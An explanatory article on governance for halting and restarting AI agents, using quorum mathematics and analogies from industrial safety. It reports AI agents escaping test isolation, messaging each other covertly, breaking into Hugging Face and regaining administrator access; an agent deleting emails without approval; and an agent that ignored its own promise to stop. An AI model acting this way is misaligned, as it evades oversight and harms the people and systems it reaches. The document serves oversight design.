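# Who may stop an AI agent and who may restart it

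## What it means to stop and restart an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act through tools, accounts and other programs with little supervision. An organisation that runs one must decide who may stop it when something looks wrong and who may restart it afterwards. Under a common proposal called asymmetric authority, any one authorised person can stop the agent without asking anyone else, but two or more must approve a restart. The number of people who must approve is the restart quorum.

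For example, a wholesaler might use an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice as it arrives by email, matches it with the purchase order and delivery record, enters the payment in the accounts and sends the instruction to the bank. Its operators, the people with authority to stop it, approve its restart, or both, are two accounts clerks, the treasurer, a security engineer and the finance director. Any one of the five can stop the agent, but three must approve before it starts paying again. One morning a clerk notices that the agent has accepted new bank details for a long-standing supplier and has already paid two invoices into the new account. The clerk cannot tell whether the supplier changed banks or a fraudster wrote to the agent in the supplier's name, and more payments to that account are queued.

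### The parts of an agent and the places to halt it

The agent's parts determine what the clerk can usefully switch off. The model is the trained system that takes in text and produces text, and it cannot pay anybody. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that when someone asks a model to send an email, it produces only a request, which becomes an action when a surrounding program carries it out. That program is ordinary software. It gives the model the invoice and the instructions, reads the reply and sends any payment request to a tool, in this case a connection to the bank. The bank accepts the request because the program holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service. All of this runs on servers, which usually belong to more than one firm. The wholesaler probably rents a machine for the program from a cloud company, while the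 model runs on its provider's machines, which also serve many other customers.

The division matters because a model's written refusal to shut down takes effect only if the program executes it. An engineer can revoke a credential or close an account whatever the model writes. Perez concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on controls that the agent cannot alter or get around. He counts at least six places where such a control could sit, and a halt at any one of them is only partial.

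| Where the halt acts | What it achieves | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry or take another route | Company using the agent |
| The program's server | The program stops | Someone can start the program again elsewhere | Company using the agent, or its cloud company |
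| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program, with tool requests already under way | Model provider |
| Computing hardware | No access to processors | Chips already in use, since export controls govern buying and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Local equipment goes dark | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also damage the logs | Utility or data centre |

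Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends the bank a file of forty payments at 9:30 for execution at noon, and the clerk has the model cut off at 10:00. The bank still pays at noon. If the clerk closes the bank connection instead, no new file can go out, but the program could still email the payment list to a colleague to enter by hand. Somebody has to telephone the bank to stop the noon file. No switch can reverse the two payments that have already gone, and the wholesaler can only ask for the money back. Perez calls completed effects like these "the blind spot of stop". In a clean halt, people therefore also cancel scheduled tasks and withdraw pending instructions.

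Specialists disagree about how hard it is to stop an AI agent. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School spoke instead of an "ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. The two are describing different tasks. Unplugging works for a machine that the company owns and can find, but it does little about a payment file at the bank or a second copy of the program in another data centre.

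*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that every level of intervention has narrow and broad versions, from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre, and that the broader version is likely to do more collateral damage. Switching off the model provider's servers would certainly stop the invoice agent, but it would also stop the work of every other customer on those servers. The person with technical control at a given level may also work for neither the model's developer nor the company using it. The wholesaler can give its five operators authority over the program, the bank credential and the rented server, but they have to ask for anything beyond that.

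### Kinds of stop and kinds of restart

The wholesaler itself can stop the agent in several ways. It can pause the program, which then sends nothing further to the model or the tools but keeps its record of the work, so a later restart loses nothing. A pause depends on the program working properly. The wholesaler can also revoke the agent's credentials. The program and the model may keep running, but the bank rejects whatever they send. This works even on a faulty program, provided the operator knows every credential the agent holds. A full shutdown erases anything the program held only in working memory, perhaps including the trace of why it accepted the new bank details. The people who later vote on a restart will want that trace. It probably makes sense for the clerk to revoke the bank credential first, then pause the program, and shut it down only after someone has copied the logs.

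A restart is any act that lets a stopped agent run again or lets a copy do the same work. The definition includes copies because an engineer could leave the stopped agent untouched and launch an identical one on another server, with the same effect on any bank account the agent uses.

Operators also have to choose whether the agent resumes from its saved record or starts afresh. Resuming reloads the invoices it has dealt with, its notes and the messages it has read. If a fraudulent email caused the trouble, resuming gives the model that email again. Starting afresh discards the email, but also the agent's record of which invoices it has paid, so the wholesaler may pay some of them twice unless the accounts hold an independent record. Starting afresh also doesn't remove the false bank details from the supplier database, where the new run will find them, or change the model that accepted the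 email.

### Controls from bookkeeping, and how they fail

The rule that several people must approve a restart derives from segregation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. One form, which bankers call maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, requires one person to enter an action and another to approve it. The wholesaler used this form before it had an agent, when one clerk entered each payment and the other released it. Such controls come from bookkeeping and banking, where whoever handled the cash was not supposed to keep the ledger as well. The military has a similar two-person rule, which for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise a wrong act by the other.

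Dividing a task among several people does not always protect it. Collusion is an agreement between people with separate duties to defeat the control together, as when two clerks invent a supplier and split the payments. An override happens when someone with higher authority sets the control aside or orders others to do so. For example, a finance director might tell two approvers to sign because the quarter ends on Friday. A workaround bypasses a control to get legitimate work done, as when a clerk uses a colleague's login to pay urgent invoices while the agent is down. A shared error is a mistake that several people make because they have the same information, training or pressure, even if they are honest and independent of their superiors. If three approvers have all read the same faulty summary of an incident, their review is little better than one person's.

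Asymmetric authority departs from the bookkeeping tradition by having a second and third person check a restart but deliberately requiring no such check on a stop. This presumes that a halt is usually safe and easy to reverse, whereas a dangerous agent can do damage in minutes. The presumption does not hold everywhere. Perez contrasts an escalator, which almost anyone can stop without adding to the danger, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. An agent that pays invoices is much closer to the escalator, but one that balances a power grid may not be.

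An agent can be stopped needlessly or restarted wrongfully. A needless stop halts an agent that was working safely. For example, the supplier really had changed banks, and the wholesaler paid forty other suppliers late for no reason. A wrongful restart lets the agent run again while the danger that justified the stop remains, such as the fraudster's account number still being in the database. Letting one person stop the agent allows quick reactions but causes more needless stops. Requiring three people to restart it makes a wrongful restart harder but also keeps a sound agent idle for longer. The size of these two effects depends on how often each person errs and how often they err together. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs.

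### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, the AI company OpenAI had to make two decisions within ten days, one about stopping AI agents and one about restarting them, and both went badly. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some safeguards off so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but some found ways to leave each other messages and get online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the alarm in early July did not know about the messages or what they meant.

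According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a test run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. The next day the company took that service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again early on 8 July.

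Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them pass their tests. Perez, citing an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the campaign to an autonomous agent system and said the model behind it was still unknown. By then the company had closed the way in, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials involved.

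That stopped the agents only partially. It shut them out of Hugging Face but left them running at OpenAI, where they then gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later the company connected the activity with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and credited Hugging Face's security team and agents with detecting and stopping the activity on their own systems.

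OpenAI then took more than a week to complete its own halt. On 20 July it blocked the test from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models that drove the attack, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version from the same family that it had missed earlier.

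The restart of 7 July is the more instructive failure. In hindsight it was wrongful, because the repairs had closed one route and left others open. The rebuild had also wiped the agents' messages, a fresh start of a kind, but the research model had undergone training during the weeks when the message exchange existed, and its agents soon set up another. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. A quorum would not obviously have prevented any of this. Three leaders voting on 7 July would have relied on the same incomplete account, unless one of them came from the team that had seen the signs in May.

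OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its published plan lists pausing, terminating and approving restoration among the decisions to allocate, but gives no number of approvers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. On 27 June, before this change, the run was allowed to continue because there was no clear reason to stop it.

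Stopping an agent remained slow for a while. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* on another agent that had reached the internet from a training environment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds exclude the time people take to notice the danger and decide to act, which is likely to be most of the remaining delay.

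## How the number of people required changes the errors

Suppose that each of n people decides separately whether to act, and that each acts with the same probability p. The probability that one particular set of j people acts and the rest do not is p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j). The number of different sets of j people is C(n, j). For example, C(3, 2) = 3, because there are three ways to pick a pair from three people. Multiplying these two figures, and adding the results for every j from k up to n, gives the probability that at least k people act:

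P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j = k to n

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) applies this formula to committees that accept or reject projects. Raising k while n stays the same makes the committee accept fewer projects, good and bad alike, and raising n while k stays the same makes it accept more of both. So a company that changes only k reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, it has to add people or improve their judgment.

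### Stopping on one person's word

When any one person can stop the agent, it keeps running only if nobody acts. If each of n operators independently has probability p of noticing a danger and acting on it, the probability of a stop is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose each of the wholesaler's five operators has a 0.4 chance of noticing a real danger on the day it arises. (This figure and the others in the example are assumptions.) All five miss it with probability 0.6^5, or about 0.08, so at least one stops the agent with probability 0.92. If two operators had to agree, the probability of a stop would be 0.66, and if three had to agree, 0.32.

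The same rule also increases needless stops. If each operator raises a false alarm on 1% of days, somebody stops the agent needlessly on about 4.9% of days, or roughly 12 times in a working year of 250 days. Requiring two people would reduce this to about once in four years, but the company would then miss a third of the real dangers instead of one in thirteen.

Philosophers call this growth in false alarms the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, and each makes an unbiased estimate of the step's value, with a random error. The step happens if even one estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If the step's true value is one standard deviation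 of the error below zero, a lone decision-maker takes it about 16% of the time, but in a group of four the chance that somebody takes it is about one half.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should talk first, hold a vote or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, two decision-makers should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four only if it exceeds 1. By that reasoning, a clerk should be slower to stop the agent because four colleagues could stop it too. But the advice fits the wholesaler badly, because everyone in the model assesses the same step, while the clerk may be the only person who has seen the changed bank details. If the clerk holds back, quite possibly nobody else will act.

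The philosophers also concede that the curse is milder when people can undo the step, and that it can help where people are otherwise too reluctant to act alone. Both points favour letting one person stop an agent. A pause of the invoice agent is easy to reverse, and OpenAI's on-call staff erred in June 2026 by letting a run continue. If operators generally hesitate, letting the most worried one decide may bring the number of stops closer to the right level.

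### Approving a restart

Suppose the wholesaler's three approvers are the treasurer, the security engineer and the finance director. Each has a 0.2 probability of wrongly approving a restart if the danger remains, and a 0.9 probability of approving one if the agent is sound. The formula gives these results.

| Approvals needed | Restart goes ahead although the danger remains | Restart goes ahead when the agent is sound |
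|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.488 | 0.999 |
| Any two of three | 0.104 | 0.972 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.729 |
| Any three of five | 0.058 | 0.991 |

Requiring all three approvers to agree cuts wrongful restarts to fewer than one in a hundred, but it also blocks more than a quarter of sound ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because any one approver can block a restart that the others rightly support.

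As the last row shows, a company has to specify who may approve a restart as well as how many people must agree. If the two clerks may also approve, so that any three of the five operators are enough, a wrongful restart is seven times as likely as when three named people must all agree. Both errors are still less likely under three of five than under two of three, but three of five takes more people's time. Repeated requests, like extra approvers, make a wrongful restart more likely. If staff can request the same unsafe restart three times and the approvers judge it afresh each time, the probability that it is approved under the two-of-three rule is 0.28.

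*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of reviewing projects. In a polyarchy, either of two reviewers can accept a project, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. In a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a project. The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than the hierarchy does.

Asymmetric authority requires broad agreement both to keep the agent running and to restart it. The stop rule can be described as a polyarchy and the restart rule as a hierarchy, but Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* points out that an approval rule can be rewritten as a veto rule. If any one of five operators can stop the agent, it runs only while none of them objects. The two rules treat silence differently, though: an operator on holiday in effect consents to a running agent, whereas an approver on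 holiday holds up a restart.

The draft also qualifies the table's assumption that each person judges the same way under every rule. In its model, reviewers set a stricter standard when they know nobody will check their acceptances, and a looser one when they expect a second review. Suppose the wholesaler's approvers relax because two colleagues are also looking, and each one's chance of wrongly approving rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The three together then approve an unsafe restart with probability 0.064, which is eight times the original figure but still lower than the 0.2 for one careful approver. They would do worse than that one approver only if each of them approved more than about 58% of unsafe restarts.

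### Errors that several approvers share

The figure of 0.008 comes from 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, which is correct only if the approvers err independently. They often don't, for instance when all three rely on an incident summary that leaves out the false account number.

Reliability engineers met this problem in backup equipment, where two pumps on the same power supply fail together. They call such events common cause failures. The simplest way to allow for them is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines it as the fraction of one component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. A component's failure rate λ then has two parts, βλ for shared failures and (1 − β)λ for independent failures.

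If 30% of each approver's wrongful approvals of a restart come from a shared cause, the 0.2 probability that an approver wrongly approves splits into 0.06 from the shared cause and 0.14 from individual error. All three approve wrongly if the shared cause occurs (probability 0.06) or if all three make individual errors at once (0.14^3, or about 0.003). The total is about 0.063, nearly eight times the 0.008 for independent approvers.

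Requiring five people to agree instead of three lowers the probability only from 0.063 to 0.060, and adding more people would never bring it below 0.06. Reducing the shared fraction from 30% to 10% would lower it to about 0.026 with the original three people. Shared errors also limit a result in Sah and Stiglitz's work, that enough fallible reviewers in the right arrangement could make perfect decisions if reviewing cost nothing, because that result depends on independent errors.

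Shared errors also weaken a rule that lets any one operator stop the agent. If 30% of each operator's misses have a common cause, such as a dashboard that doesn't show changes to bank details, the chance that at least one of the five catches a danger drops from 0.92 to about 0.8.

Whether 30% is realistic for people has to be measured. For equipment it would be high. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, gives between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist, which R. A. Humphreys proposed in 1987, reaches 30% only when a system gets the worst mark on every item. It gives the most weight to operating procedures, ahead of physical separation. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary, so these values are rough even for machines. Three managers who read the same summary under the same deadline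 could plausibly share more of their errors than badly installed sensors do.

A misleading summary might fool the treasurer and the finance director but not a security engineer who reads the logs. Another limitation of the beta factor is that it can't represent this case, because it assumes that a shared cause makes everyone wrong together. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a second model in which each of three components fails with some probability when a shared shock occurs. If that probability is 0.2, a shock disables all three components 0.8% of the time and at least two of them 10.4% of the time, the same figures as in the restart table. The voting rule therefore still matters after a shared shock in this model, unlike in the beta-factor model.

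To reduce shared errors, engineers separate the root cause from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. At the wholesaler, the false account number is the root cause and the shared summary is the coupling factor. An agent that wrote the incident summary would also be a coupling factor. The company may not be able to prevent every false number, but it can break the coupling by having the security engineer read the raw logs while the treasurer calls the supplier at a phone number from an old contract.

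### Voting in industrial safety systems

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic systems that shut down a process when, for instance, the pressure gets too high. Their designers face the wholesaler's choice, with sensors in place of people. In a one-out-of-two system, either sensor can trigger the shutdown. A two-out-of-two system requires both sensors to agree, and a two-out-of-three system requires any two of the three to agree. According to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, one-out-of-two doubles the potential for needless shutdowns compared with a single sensor, while two-out-of-two doubles the chance of failing to shut down in an emergency.

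Two-out-of-three is the usual compromise. According to the refining trade magazine PTQ (*Q2 2024 Issue*, 2024), it is better than a single sensor at both catching a real danger and avoiding a needless trip, but it is no better than one-out-of-two at the first or two-out-of-two at the second.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) shows how to calculate the rate of needless trips. Suppose each sensor gives a false trip once in ten years, a repair takes a day, and 10% of false trips have a shared cause. A one-out-of-two system then shuts the plant down needlessly once in five years, and a two-out-of-three system does so about once in a century. Almost all of the two-out-of-three system's needless shutdowns come from shared causes, because two sensors rarely give independent false trips on the same day.

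Safety engineers also count false trips as a danger as well as an expense. Ye complains that many of them calculate only how often a system fails to act, although an industry standard also requires them to set a limit on false trips. Operators who see too many false trips stop trusting the system and may bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error. The wholesaler's 12 needless stops a year are therefore a reason to worry about safety as well as late payments. The staff would have to restart the agent correctly each time, and they might start ignoring the clerk who keeps stopping it.

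Sensors watch continuously and vote at once, but a second operator may be asleep or in a meeting. A two-of-three rule for people would therefore add a delay that the formula leaves out, and the agent would keep making payments during that delay. A company could instead apply the two-of-three rule to automatic monitors and let any human operator stop the agent alone.

### Comparing the costs

These probabilities don't determine which rule is best, because the two errors rarely do equal harm. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares requiring approval from both of two reviewers with requiring it from only one. The choice matters only when the reviewers disagree. Requiring both is right if, among the proposals they disagree on, the bad ones would lose more than the good ones would earn.

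The same reasoning works for the wholesaler's three approvers. Let a be the share of proposed restarts that are sound, G the loss from blocking a sound one, and L the loss from a wrongful restart. Moving from two approvals to three lowers the chance of a wrongful restart by 0.096, from 0.104 to 0.008, and the chance of a sound one by 0.243, from 0.972 to 0.729. The third approval is worth having if

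(1 − a) × L × 0.096 > a × G × 0.243

If nine in ten proposed restarts are sound, requiring a third signature is worthwhile only if a wrongful restart would cost at least 23 times as much as blocking a sound one. If a blocked restart costs £2,000 in staff time and late fees, that threshold is about £46,000, which a fraudster could take in a few invoices. If 30% of wrongful approvals are shared among the approvers, the third approver prevents only about half as many wrongful restarts, so the threshold roughly doubles.

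Sah and Stiglitz (1988) prove a general version of this result. A committee should require at least a majority to approve a proposal if its members are more likely to pass a bad proposal than to refuse a good one, and if the expected loss from the bad proposals exceeds the expected gain from the good ones. The wholesaler's approvers meet the first condition because each has a 0.2 chance of passing a bad restart and a 0.1 chance of refusing a good one. Since nine in ten restarts are sound, the second condition holds if the loss from a bad restart, L, is more than nine times the gain from a good one, G.

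Stopping the agent on one operator's word, instead of waiting for two, catches an extra 26% of real dangers but causes needless stops on an extra 4.8% of safe days. If a real danger arises on one day in 250, the single-person rule is better when missing a danger costs more than about 46 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop costs £500 for a morning's delay, that threshold is £23,000. If danger arose on one day in 25, the threshold would be only about four and a half times the cost of a needless stop.

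Asymmetric authority is right when the losses meet both thresholds. The invoice agent's losses probably do, because late payments are a nuisance but stolen money is hard to recover.

### When a stop is the costlier error

Stopping an agent can do more harm than leaving it running when people depend on it from minute to minute. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. At least 100 cars were affected, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, the cars had lost contact with the company's servers, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. Several drivers ran into the back of stationary cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

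No operator ordered that halt, but a person who stopped the whole fleet the same way would have caused the same trouble. Such a stop also harms people who never chose to use the service. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that American regulators pressed developers in July over driverless cars that got in the way of emergency crews.

If such a fleet had five operators with the wholesaler's error rates, and any one of them could stop it, they would needlessly halt a city's taxis on about 18 days a year. Even if a missed danger did 10 times as much harm as a needless halt, that ratio would be far below the threshold of 46, so requiring two people to stop the fleet would be the better rule.

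Changing what a stop does may be better still. A taxi that pulls over before halting does much less harm than one that halts in a traffic lane, so it is safer to let one person order the stop. Chinese regulators seem to have reached a similar conclusion. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft national standard, finished in June 2026, requires a driverless car with a poor connection to handle the situation itself rather than leave it to remote staff.

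A restart can also be partial. Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that cars reappeared about four months later, mostly on quieter suburban roads. Baidu had still not published the specific cause of the failure. Restarting in a few districts limits the damage if the fault remains, so a company might reasonably require fewer approvals for that than for restarting the whole fleet. The wholesaler could likewise let two approvers restart the agent for invoices under £500 and keep the full quorum for the rest.

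## Letting any one person stop the agent

The wholesaler's five operators each had an assumed 0.4 chance of noticing a real danger and stopping the agent. To do so, an operator has to notice the danger, believe they are allowed to act on it, reach a working control and pass any identity check. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed about 41% of the time, and making any one of them certain would raise that to 51%. The agent then has to end up in a safe state, where it does no further harm even if nobody attends to it.

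### Who may order a stop

The red emergency stop button on a machine is the most open arrangement, while other fields attach conditions to stopping. According to Perez, ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions.

| Setting | Who may act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | The escalator stops at once |
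| Toyota assembly line | Any worker on the line, by pulling the andon cord | A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they cannot fix the fault within the work step |
| Company with a stop-work policy | Any worker who thinks a job is unsafe | The job stops |
| American workplace under federal law | An employee who reasonably fears death or serious injury | The employee may refuse the work, but the plant keeps running |
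| California oil refinery | Any employee, and the qualified operator in charge | The employee may recommend a shutdown, and the operator may order one |
| Modern British train | Any passenger | The brakes apply at a platform; between stations the driver decides where to stop |

The right to order a stop is narrower mainly where a badly timed stop is itself dangerous. California wrote its refinery rule after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. An employee who smells gas may be the first to know about a leak, but may not know whether closing a particular valve would make it worse. The rule therefore leaves the order to stop to the operator in charge of the unit. The drawback is that stopping then depends on a second person, who may be busy or unconvinced.

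The wholesaler can follow the rule for escalators. The passenger alarm is a better model for driverless taxis. Under that model, any passenger could ask the taxi to pull over.

Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, staff warned drivers of an obstruction with detonators, small explosive charges clipped to the rail. Guards and gatekeepers carried them too, so people outside the signal box could also stop a train. A driver who ran over a detonator had to stop, and if no further signal followed, had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The wholesaler could adopt the same default by having its agent pause whenever the monitoring feed stops. Baidu's taxis in Wuhan did roughly this in March 2026, but they stopped in the middle of traffic.

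### Dangers that people see and do not stop

At 2:51 one morning in November 2014, high-pressure alarms began to sound at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Everyone in the control room had the alarms, but the staff missed the danger because they blamed a long-standing problem with condensation in the vent pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

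Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button, even though the danger was in plain view. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

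Indifference is probably not the whole explanation. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A fight is different from an accident, but the two riders who pulled at McCluskey were evidently willing to help. They may not have thought of the button, or may not have known they were allowed to press it.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. She hurt her hand, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). Passers-by had also pressed the stop button during another entrapment in June. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) records no injury in that case.

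The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of the death. The circumstances also differed, since the rescuer in July was riding just ahead of the woman, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports, whereas in February riders went past on a parallel staircase. With so few incidents, we cannot tell which of these mattered. Reminding people that they may press the button takes little effort, so it is worth doing anyway.

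Pilots know they may stop, but they rarely do. When an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, the crew should abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. Crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most of the others presumably end in an ordinary landing, and each one makes the rule seem less necessary. Similarly, a clerk who has let ten odd-looking payments through without trouble may let the eleventh through too, particularly if restarting the agent takes days.

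People interrupt AI agents fairly often when they are watching them and little is lost by stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analyses millions of interactions with its programming agent, Claude Code, and with agents that customers built on its models. According to jc-aiwiki, an online wiki that summarises the study, people who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users did so in about 9%. But the use of automatic approval for all the agent's actions also rose, from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced.

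The experienced users checked fewer actions beforehand but stepped in more often afterwards. Practice may teach people when to intervene, although those who keep using the product may also differ from those who give up. The figures are weak evidence about emergencies, because many interruptions only redirect the work. The user is also the only person who could step in, whereas each of the wholesaler's operators can assume that somebody else will. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, so half of all turns end before a person has had much time to notice anything.

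### Stops in recorded AI incidents

Perez measured how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the remaining 1,400 using fixed definitions. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had registered in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

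Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 remaining incidents, or about 80%. In 340 of these, someone had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the other 632, no one had a way to stop it, though one was possible. Perez classified what was missing as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126.

Institutions caused most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies issued orders in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. Only 32 were technical stops inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

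Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simple tools. In 30 of the 35 cases where such a system had no stop, the missing element was technology. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most involved vehicles or robots, so the data contain very little about systems like the invoice agent.

The database behind the 80% figure collects things that went wrong and would seldom include a stop that quietly prevented harm, so the figure does not show how often attempts to stop an AI system fail. Perez also did not count withdrawals after the harm was complete as stops. His no-stop cases therefore include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, although no bystander could have stopped the car in time.

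The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Their scores adjusted for chance agreement were 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He also treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, and the figure of 506 depends heavily on that choice.

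The 340 unused stops matter most for a company deciding who may stop its own agent. Lack of legal authority is a smaller obstacle because the company runs the agent itself and can give its staff permission with a memo. The pilots' record suggests that getting staff to use that permission is harder.

### Reaching a control that works

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. She had first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, and her real one was much larger. The agent started deleting messages without asking. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

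AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) links the failure to context compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the rest fits into the model. Compaction dropped the instruction to seek approval. The entry describes attempted deletions, but OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

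Yue was allowed to stop the agent and noticed the danger in time to try. Her commands from the phone probably reached the model as more text in the conversation, which could stop the agent only if the model acted on it. At the computer, she could end the program itself. If the wholesaler's only reliable switch is in the server room, a clerk at home on a Saturday is allowed to stop the agent but can't. The clerk needs a control that works from a phone and acts directly on the program or the bank credential.

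An agent's promise to stop is no substitute for a person's ability to stop it, even if the agent doesn't resist shutdown as some models have in experiments. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks. One agent, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then replied whenever somebody new wrote to it. It had no way to block incoming messages or halt its own processing.

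Operators also need confirmation that a stop has worked. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An operator who presses the stop button and sees nothing change may also try something more drastic, such as cutting the server's power and losing the logs.

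### Coming to rest in a safe state

On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

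The firefighters at Lac-Mégantic were right to shut down a burning locomotive, but it was also holding the train in place. Software can have the same hidden dependence. The invoice agent, for example, might keep disputed payments on hold by renewing a block at the bank every morning. If a clerk stopped the agent, the blocks would lapse and the bank would pay. The company should find these dependences before anyone needs to stop the agent, and add a safeguard for each that doesn't rely on it. After the accident, Canadian and American regulators similarly issued orders on how to secure an unattended train.

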